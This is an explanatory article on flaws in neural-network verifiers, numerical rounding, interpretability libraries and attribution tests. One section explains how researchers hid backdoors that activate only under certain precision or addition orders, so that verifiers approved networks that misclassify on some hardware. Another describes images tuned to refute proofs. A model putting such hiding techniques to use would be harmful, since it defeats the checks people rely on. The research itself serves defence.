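| Network | Limit | Numbers in input | Planted counterexamples | False proofs, α,β-CROWN (neurons / input) | False proofs, NeuralSAT (neurons / input) | False proofs, Marabou 2023 |
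|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.2 | 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave up to 10 each. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

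Without the planted counterexamples, a developer who picked the verifier that claimed to prove the most statements would have picked a faulty one. Marabou 2023 also claimed to prove all 20 ordinary statements about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. On the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed to prove 70% to 75% of the ordinary statements, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. Nobody knows whether these ordinary statements are true.

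Marabou's developers suspect the error comes from how their tool interacts with the quadratic programming engine in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Zhou and colleagues write that the specific cause is still unknown.

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four networks with 36 hidden counterexamples. One bug made the bounds too tight by a chosen percentage. No false proof appeared until the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. Another bug randomly discarded some of the cases created by branching, and the first false proof appeared when the discarded share reached 38% to 45%.

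So a verifier that ignored a third of its cases would have passed the benchmark on these networks. This is probably because every split turns one case into two, so the list of open cases keeps growing if fewer than half of the new ones disappear. The tool then runs out of time before it can declare anything proved. The benchmark is better at finding errors that make proofs easy to complete.

### One library behind two tools

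α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different research groups and search for proofs in different ways. NeuralSAT borrows its search from programs that solve logic puzzles, and when a combination of assumptions fails, it learns a rule that excludes similar combinations. On the average-pooling network with nine planted counterexamples, both tools nevertheless declared all nine false statements proved when splitting on neurons.

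Zhou and colleagues traced the error to auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools used to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and replaces the values in each window with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. The two are often equal, so that the windows sit side by side, and PyTorch makes them equal by default. The error arose because auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if they were always equal.

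The auto_LiRPA library returned wrong bounds, with no error message, for networks in SoundnessBench whose averaging windows did not move by the step size it assumed. In a row of five values, a window three values wide produces three averages if it moves one value at a time, but only one if it moves three at a time, so bounds calculated for one layout do not apply to the other. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used auto_LiRPA's bounds, so they could produce a false proof even if all their later steps were correct.

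Agreement between the two tools was therefore weak evidence about pooling layers. Checking α,β-CROWN's nine proofs with NeuralSAT would have confirmed all nine. PyRAT gave no answer on any of the pooling statements, true or false, so it would not have exposed the errors either. A user has to find out which libraries and solvers two verifiers share before counting them as independent.

Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and the fix went into both verifiers. Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh co-wrote both the benchmark and the paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, so the benchmark exposed a fault in their own work.

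Shared code is still common. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that entered VNN-COMP in 2026, also builds on auto_LiRPA. Bright, another new entrant, implements similar bound methods in its own code. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. Separately written programs are better checks on one another, but they can still share a mistake in the published method, and an AI that writes one may have learned from the older tools' public code.

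### Penalties in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for no answer. A tool that guessed "proved" would therefore gain points on average if it was right more than 15 times out of 16. In practice it could be wrong more often and still gain points, because the organisers cannot detect a false proof when nobody has a counterexample. Scores on each benchmark also cannot fall below zero. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 statements correctly on a text-classification benchmark, but 86 penalties brought its total to −3,270 points. Its score there was recorded as 0, and it still finished fourth overall.

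SobolBox guesses whether a statement is true by sampling inputs and refining the most extreme ones. It declares the statement proved if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the competition accepted 204 of its proofs and gave it full marks on two benchmarks.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) scored the results twice because rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. When a counterexample had to work exactly on the organisers' machine, the verifiers received 62 penalties: 55 for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. With a tolerance of one millionth, they received 495.

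The tolerance let more counterexamples count, which added 433 penalties, all for proofs that the strict rule had accepted. SobolBox lost 382 of its 1,122 accepted proofs. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, lost 19, CORA 18, NeuralSAT 12, PyRAT 2 and α,β-CROWN none. Some of these counterexamples may exist only because of the tolerance, so some of the 433 proofs may be correct. For 2026, the organisers changed the rule so that a borderline counterexample earns points for the tool that found it but doesn't count against another tool's proof.

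The 2026 penalty counts are also easy to misread because they combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties. Its developer explains that a late bug had corrupted its counterexamples, so the count is little evidence of how reliable its proofs were. NeuralSAT received 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. PyRAT, Vibecheck, Bright, NNV and its Python successor n2v received none.

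The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 statements about two networks:

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN's penalty was almost certainly for a rejected counterexample. The organisers list the correct answer to that statement as unknown, and they could only have rejected a proof if another tool had refuted it. NeuralSAT's eight penalties are harder to interpret. They all concern statements that α,β-CROWN refuted, but the organisers' red crosses mark only a penalty. NeuralSAT may have declared these statements proved, or it may have submitted counterexamples that failed the check.

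The best evidence of soundness here is for CORA and SuperSimple. Neither found a counterexample to any of the 45 false statements, so their proof methods were tested on all of them, and neither tool declared any of them proved. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 45, which shows that its search worked but is a weaker test of its proofs. Zhou and colleagues had recommended training new networks whenever verifiers became able to find the hidden counterexamples.

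The new version also omits the kinds of network that exposed the earlier bugs. It uses only fully connected and convolutional layers with the max(0, x) activation. In the original tests, every false proof involved average pooling, tanh (a smooth activation function) or a vision transformer.

For another 2026 benchmark, SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logic formulas, half of which had a solution, and translated each into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. The correct answers are therefore known. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. These networks also use only the simple activation.

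The vision-transformer benchmark from 2023 is still in use, and its 2026 results resemble Marabou's. Ladner and colleagues list ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, as having proved all 200 statements, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may be good at transformers, but on a benchmark of large convolutional networks it proved only 35 statements, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. That difference is a reason to check the transformer result, which nobody has confirmed or refuted, before relying on it.

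### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could avoid this uncertainty by providing a witness for its proofs, as it already does for counterexamples. Some verifiers write out each step of a proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the small network with margin 1.5 − a − b, the proof could be:

1. a ≤ (1 + x)/2
2. b ≤ (1 − x)/2
3. Therefore a + b ≤ 1
4. Therefore the margin is at least 0.5

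The checker can check these lines regardless of how the verifier found them. It can confirm the first one by testing x = −1 and x = 1, because the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. If the verifier used branching, the proof must cover each case and show that the cases together cover the whole region. Both kinds of bug that Zhou and colleagues planted then appear in the proof, a bound that is too tight as a false inequality and a discarded case as a gap.

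They point out that proof production is tied to particular verifiers, so it can't be used to test most others. A proof gets longer with every case, and hard statements need many cases. The checker also has to interpret the network correctly. If it had used auto_LiRPA to interpret the pooling layers, it could have accepted the same false bounds. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal, so tools can still earn full points without them.

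ACT also includes a less demanding check, which runs the network on sample inputs and confirms that the results fall within the calculated bounds. In the example with neurons wrongly capped at 0.8, running the network at x = 1 would give a = 1 and expose the bug. The check needs no planted counterexample and works on any network that the tool can run. But it covers only the sampled inputs, so a bound that is wrong only near one corner of a region with 4 × 10²² corners would usually pass.

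## When the tool analyses a copy of the model

Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the model people actually run. Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the chip that runs the network rounds almost every result. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when a library rewrites a model's code so that they can read its activations. Their findings describe the rewritten version, which may not behave like the original.

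### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion), but just above that it can store only every second one. The number 2⁵³ + 1 is halfway between two storable numbers, and the default rule rounds it down to 2⁵³.

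Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the consequence with a sum of three terms:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

If a computer using double precision adds 1 to a large enough number and then subtracts that number, it loses the 1 in the first step and gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1. This example rounds every result down (towards minus infinity), but the default rule, rounding to the nearest storable number, gives the same two answers. The result also depends on the number format. Worked from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision (32-bit) and 1 in double precision.

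Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds or thousands of terms. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel, and the split can depend on the chip, the library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Batch size also explains most of the variation in the outputs of online language models, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025). Servers group requests into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is.

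A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call this guarantee theoretical soundness. Practical soundness is a stronger condition, which requires the range to contain every result that the deployed network could produce.

Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. The exact answer is 512. Adding from left to right also gives 512, because 2⁵³ + 512 can be stored exactly, so a verifier that uses this order proves that the neuron's output is always 512. But a chip that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and ends with 0, so the proof is wrong for that chip.

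If the hardware always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can compute valid bounds by using the same order and precision. If the order can vary, Szász and colleagues prove that the usual bounds can miss a possible output. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, which would make an efficient method for long sums unlikely to exist.

### Images that refuted a verifier's proofs

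Verifiers had occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks before anyone tried to cause such errors on purpose. The first systematic attempt was by Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, which turns the statement to be proved into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi. Their method has three steps:

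1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves the statement, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make it fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the limit that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Keep the changes that reduce the margin, and stop when the label changes.

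The experiment covered five implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image, all available through PyTorch. Each was tested on 32 images from CIFAR-10 and 32 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for a total of 320 cases. There was a counterexample in 82 of them, and every implementation failed at least eight times. Winograd, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors than the others, did worst, failing in 32 of its 64 cases.

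Each counterexample shows that the proof is wrong, but the images were tuned to lie at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved the statement for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones, so this method did not lead it to a false proof.

Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN by designing the network as well. Their network compares a constant, 0.0000001, with a neuron whose output is always 0 in exact arithmetic. CROWN correctly calculates that the neuron stays at 0 and reports that the label is safe. On real hardware, rounding errors can push the neuron above the constant and change the label.

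Jia and Rinard reject the use of a fixed safety margin, such as proving robustness for a limit of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999. A hostile designer can defeat any fixed margin by multiplying the network's scores by a large constant, which enlarges the rounding errors too.

### Networks that behave differently on different hardware

Szász and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. They took an MNIST classifier and added detector neurons like the one with 512 ones. When the detector gives its normal result, the classifier is 98.11% accurate. Otherwise the backdoor changes the labels, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The trigger is the hardware or software that runs the network, so the images can be ordinary.

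Three backdoors that respond to the order of addition were tested in eight environments, which combined two libraries (PyTorch, and Flux for the Julia language), an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. The first backdoor, Order1, was active in five of the eight. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the backdoored model's accuracy was 0.11% when the images came one at a time but 98.11% when they came in batches of ten, so a developer who tested it in batches of ten would have seen nothing wrong.

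Other backdoors depend on numerical precision, so a network works normally in 64-bit arithmetic but fails in 32-bit, or the reverse. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

| Backdoor responds to | Environments where it was active | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | all eight |
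| Order of addition, Order1 | 5 of 8 | none |
| Order of addition, Order2 | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of addition, Order3 | 0 of 8 | all eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck. Those verifiers may have used wider ranges, or happened to add the numbers in a different order.

The precision result is the most worrying, since anyone can move a network from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. Order3 is weaker evidence because none of the eight environments activated it. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all. These attacks also require someone to plant the detector neurons. That threat is realistic for a company that accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it, but much less so if the company trained the network itself.

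### Certificates that allow for rounding

Many of the verifiers in the annual competition, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic, according to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray studied a simpler kind of tool, which limits how fast a network's margin can change. If the margin at the original image is m, the limit is ε, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the tool certifies the image when:

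m > L · ε

If the margin is 1, L is 2 and the distance limit is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, so it stays above zero. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L is usually an overestimate, so the tool usually overestimates how far the margin can fall. Murray wanted to know whether this was enough to offset rounding errors.

Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof that it is correct. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at limits between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual limits, a PGD attack found no counterexample near any certified test image. Rounding therefore appeared harmless in practice for these networks, though the attack could have missed counterexamples.

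Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses small digits that separate the classes. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing photos, and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search could have missed other false certificates.

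Murray's new certificate subtracts two allowances for rounding:

m̂ − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m̂ is the margin that the deployed network computes. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within the limit. In the example above, if both were 0.1, a margin of 0.2 would remain and the certificate would hold, but it would fail if both were 0.25. The mathematical bound holds for any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order.

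Murray reports how many test inputs lose their certificates under the stricter rule, with every network running in 32-bit arithmetic. In the last column, measurements from an additional 64-bit run of the network replace some worst-case estimates.

| Network's task | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, rounding included | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
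| Fashion MNIST, clothes | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, characters | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced, characters | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10, photos | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on EMNIST-ByClass with the same network design. Rounding errors grow with input size, and CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times the limit, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

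The new certifier takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a preparation step of up to about three minutes per network. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. ERAN, an older public tool that accounts for rounding, verified at most 0.02% of images on four of five networks in its 32-bit mode.

Murray's method, however, certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because the worst-case rounding errors become too large. That rules out many current systems, since specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. The certifier handles only fully connected networks, and it is written in Python without a correctness proof. Murray also found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero, which the main proof does not allow for. Murray ran the networks outside TensorFlow and worked out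 an extension for this case, but has not machine-checked it.

Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, prepared 912 pieces of neural-network code in C with known correct answers. One concerns SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a larger input of 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

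Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on this code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the examples and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the hardware can round each result back to the exact value, so the verifier and the deployed network agree.

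### How interpretability libraries read a model

For these tools, the risk that the copy runs different code from the original model is greater than the risk from small numerical differences, because most interpretability results do not depend on the eighth digit of an activation.

To read an activation, a library attaches a small function called a hook to a part of the model. When that part has computed its output, the hook can save the output or replace it. If the hook replaces it, the rest of the model continues with the new value. For example, a researcher might set the output of one layer to zero and see how much this changes the logits, the scores that a language model gives to each possible next word.

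Hugging Face's models use different names for the same parts. The layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, are under "transformer.h", while those of Llama are under "model.layers". TransformerLens originally rewrote every model in one uniform form and loaded the original weights into it. Researchers could then use the same analysis code on many models, but somebody had to adapt each new design by hand.

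A small omission can make the rewritten model compute something different from the original. Google's Gemma models, for instance, multiply each word's initial activations by a constant. If the new code leaves this out, the program still runs and the hooks still return numbers of the right shape. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists this error and others, such as wrong settings for word positions and a missing cap on the logits.

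NNsight wraps the model's original code instead of analysing a copy. According to its documentation, users write ordinary Python that reads or edits internal values, and the library runs it in step with the model's computation. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds uniform names on top of NNsight, so that "transformer.h" in GPT-2 becomes "layers", the name used for the same part of every supported model.

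TransformerLens has since moved to the same approach. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's code and supports 48 model designs. Larson, who maintains the library, calls any divergence in the old rewritten models "a latent source of bugs". The old loader still works in version 3, so a study that reports only using TransformerLens may have used either the rewritten model or the original code.

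### How large the differences are

Dumas writes that custom implementations introduce "numerical mismatch with the original models", but gives no measurements. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* compares its rewritten version of Mixtral with the default model. In 16-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was about 0.002.

Mixtral sends each word through a few of its sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have scores of 0.3001 and 0.3000, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order and send the word to a different expert. The final logits can then change by far more than the rounding difference. Rounding differences that are harmless in most models can therefore matter in models that choose between experts.

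Some differences are deliberate. By default, the old loader adjusted the weights to make activations easier to interpret. One adjustment subtracts the average logit from each logit, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the gaps between logits, but a direct comparison of logits would show an error of 3.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that some analyses give wrong results without these adjustments to the weights. One such analysis is the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into scores for the next word. The new loader leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the adjustments, so the user can compare the copy with the original before applying them.

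Even a wrapped model may differ from the one the public uses. To read the attention weights, nnterp must switch to a slower version of the attention code, because the faster versions do not expose them.

A company may also serve the model with different software. In an undated forum post, *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user compares Hugging Face's code with vLLM, a program for serving language models. The log probabilities differed by about 0.001 to 0.002, which changed the scores the user got from an explanation tool. The Hugging Face values in the post all look like 16-bit numbers, so rounding may explain much of the gap.

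### What nnterp checks when it loads a model

nnterp runs four quick tests:

- Each part of the model returns an array of the expected shape.
- The attention weights for each word add up to 1.
- Editing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality in the computation.

These tests can catch a hook attached to the wrong part, or a change in Hugging Face's code like the one in version 4.54. They do not compare the model's numbers with a reference, so a rewritten Gemma without its constant could pass all four. nnterp avoids that particular error by running the original code.

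nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also lists what the library cannot guarantee. A model might change its attention weights after the hook has read them, in which case the researcher would be studying numbers that the model does not use. Renaming the parts might also cause odd behaviour in rare cases. The library warns users if nobody has run the tests with their versions of transformers and NNsight.

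### Comparing the copy with the original

A user can test a copy by giving it and the original the same text, subtracting one set of logits from the other and looking at the largest difference. Both should use the same number format and the same attention code, and any random dropping of activations, a common training technique, should be off. TransformerLens publishes the differences it normally sees between its wrapped models and Hugging Face's:

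| Number format and attention code | Normal largest difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, slower "eager" attention | below 0.00005; 0.0001 or more is suspicious |
| 32-bit, faster "sdpa" attention | below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format), eager attention | below 0.01 |

If the difference is too large, the user can repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. A difference caused by rounding shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug stays about the same size. TransformerLens then recommends comparing the two models part by part, starting with the first layer, to find where they first differ.

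The example code in the guide uses a text of a single token (a word or piece of a word), which is enough to expose most bugs. But a single token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so it cannot expose an error in how the copy handles word positions. The guide therefore moves on to texts of 5 to 10 tokens and then to longer ones. In some models, including versions of Mistral, each token can draw only on a fixed number of recent tokens. An error in that setting appears only when the text is longer than that number.

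The right tolerance also depends on the size of the reported effect. If removing a component changes a logit by 0.5, a mismatch of 0.01 between the copy and the original hardly matters. If the change is only 0.005, the same mismatch is twice as large, and the researcher should repeat the experiment at higher precision before attributing the effect to the original model.

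## Unit tests for tools that explain single predictions

A feature-attribution tool scores how much each input contributed to one output, such as a bank's decision about one applicant. These scores can be wrong even when the tool runs on the exact model that a company uses. Nobody can look up the correct scores for a large network, so researchers test the tools on networks simple enough to work out by hand or on networks with random weights, or they check whether the scores fit the model's behavior.

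### A model with three inputs

Take a model that multiplies three inputs by fixed weights and adds the results:

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃

If the inputs are 2, 1 and 4, the output is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. Setting the first input to 0 lowers the output by 6, setting the second to 0 lowers it by 2, and setting the third to 0 raises it by 4. The scores are therefore 6, 2 and −4, which add up to the output.

Even these scores depend on the baseline values, which are used in place of absent inputs. If the baseline is 1 instead of 0 for every input, the scores are 3, 0 and −3. The second input gets 0 because its value equals the baseline.

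Now add an interaction between the first two inputs:

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂

The output rises to 6. The extra 2 comes from the product, which disappears if either input is 0, so arithmetic alone can't settle which of them should get the credit. With a baseline of 0, several reasonable rules give different answers:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add input 1 before input 2 | 6 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
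| Add input 2 before input 1 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley values) | 7 | 3 | −4 | 6 |
| Remove one input at a time from the full set | 8 | 4 | −4 | 8 |

SHAP uses the third rule. LIME, the other widely used method, creates random variants of the input, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights of that linear model are the scores, so the scores depend on which variants LIME creates.

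SHAP also needs a rule for filling in missing inputs. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income both per month and per year, but its model uses only the monthly figure. If the tool fills in missing values from other applicants at random, the yearly figure gets a score of 0. If it estimates them from the values it still has, the yearly figure reveals the monthly one, and the two share the credit equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

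Some explanations disagree simply because the tools try too few combinations of present and absent inputs. With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, so the tools try only a sample. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the scores by regression, to explain the same predictions ten times each on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. The model's outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, but the average distance between two of the explanations was about 83,000 with 25 samples, probably because 25 samples are too few to determine 30 scores. With 125 samples, the average distance was 0.21. The default in Captum, a popular explanation library for PyTorch, was 25.

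### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a negative control for attribution tools. They randomized an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new saliency maps, which show the score of every pixel, with the original. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one.

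The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. The failed maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photo without using any model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map may conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

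The first version of the paper overstated this result by claiming that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights completely. Adebayo corrects the claim on the page that hosts the code. Randomizing the lower layers does distort the method's maps, but randomizing the higher layers does not. The correction does not change the paper's conclusions.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average for each pixel by that pixel's change from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0, so a white digit on a black background stays visible in the map even if the weights are random. Randomizing the weights does change the signs of the scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reanalysis in which Integrated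 Gradients passed once the comparison took the signs into account.

The choice of images also matters. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each picture combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. In the examples shown, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photos for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

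Binder and colleagues found two further problems with the check. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it does not resemble the map from before the randomization. Second, randomizing a layer may barely change the network. In a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, skip connections carry activations around each block of layers, so much of the original signal survives and a correct explanation should change little. They recommend using the check only to test whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

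Researchers are still tempted to rank these methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges these shortcomings and uses the check only as a complementary test. But it also treats the unusually large changes in maps from two of its own methods as proof of an exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights, even though noise would also produce large changes.

### Networks with weights set by hand

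Randomization can expose a tool that ignores the model, but it can't show whether the scores for a trained model are right. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built positive controls for this purpose in *XAI-Units*. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each computes a known formula, and paired each network with artificial data. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in ordinary software.

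They ran Captum's versions of seven methods on 1,000 test inputs per network and repeated everything five times. Besides the methods already described, these included InputXGradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, and DeepLIFT, which compares every neuron's activation with its value on a baseline input. All seven had an error of 0.005 or less on a plain weighted sum, but they generally did worse on the other networks. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores, except in the third column, which gives the mean squared score of inputs that should have received 0.

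| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Irrelevant inputs | Meaningful zeros | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0 | 62.915 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InputXGradient | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
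| LIME, lasso regression | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

In the conflict network, one input cancels another. Lee and colleagues compare this to a medical model in which a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. If the temperature would lower the risk by 5 points, the benchmark's answer is −5 for the temperature and +5 for the drug. The three gradient-based methods give both a score of 0, because the cancellation switches off the neuron that carries the signal, so its gradient is 0. Exact Shapley values would be −2.5 and +2.5, since the drug comes first in half of the orders of adding the inputs, and the temperature then changes nothing.

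The interaction results depend even more on a convention. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 1 for young applicants and by 3 for old ones. For an old applicant with a salary of 2, the output is 6. The benchmark removes salary first, so it assigns all 6 points to salary and 0 to age, whereas Shapley values assign 4 to salary and 2 to age. The benchmark therefore marks Shapley value sampling as wrong even if it computes Shapley values exactly. An applicant could reasonably prefer the Shapley answer, since being old tripled the effect of the salary.

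KernelSHAP had more than eight times the error of Shapley value sampling on the conflict network. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so convention doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP is inaccurate because it fits a linear model to a non-linear one. But that regression gives exact Shapley values with enough samples, so too few samples is a more likely cause.

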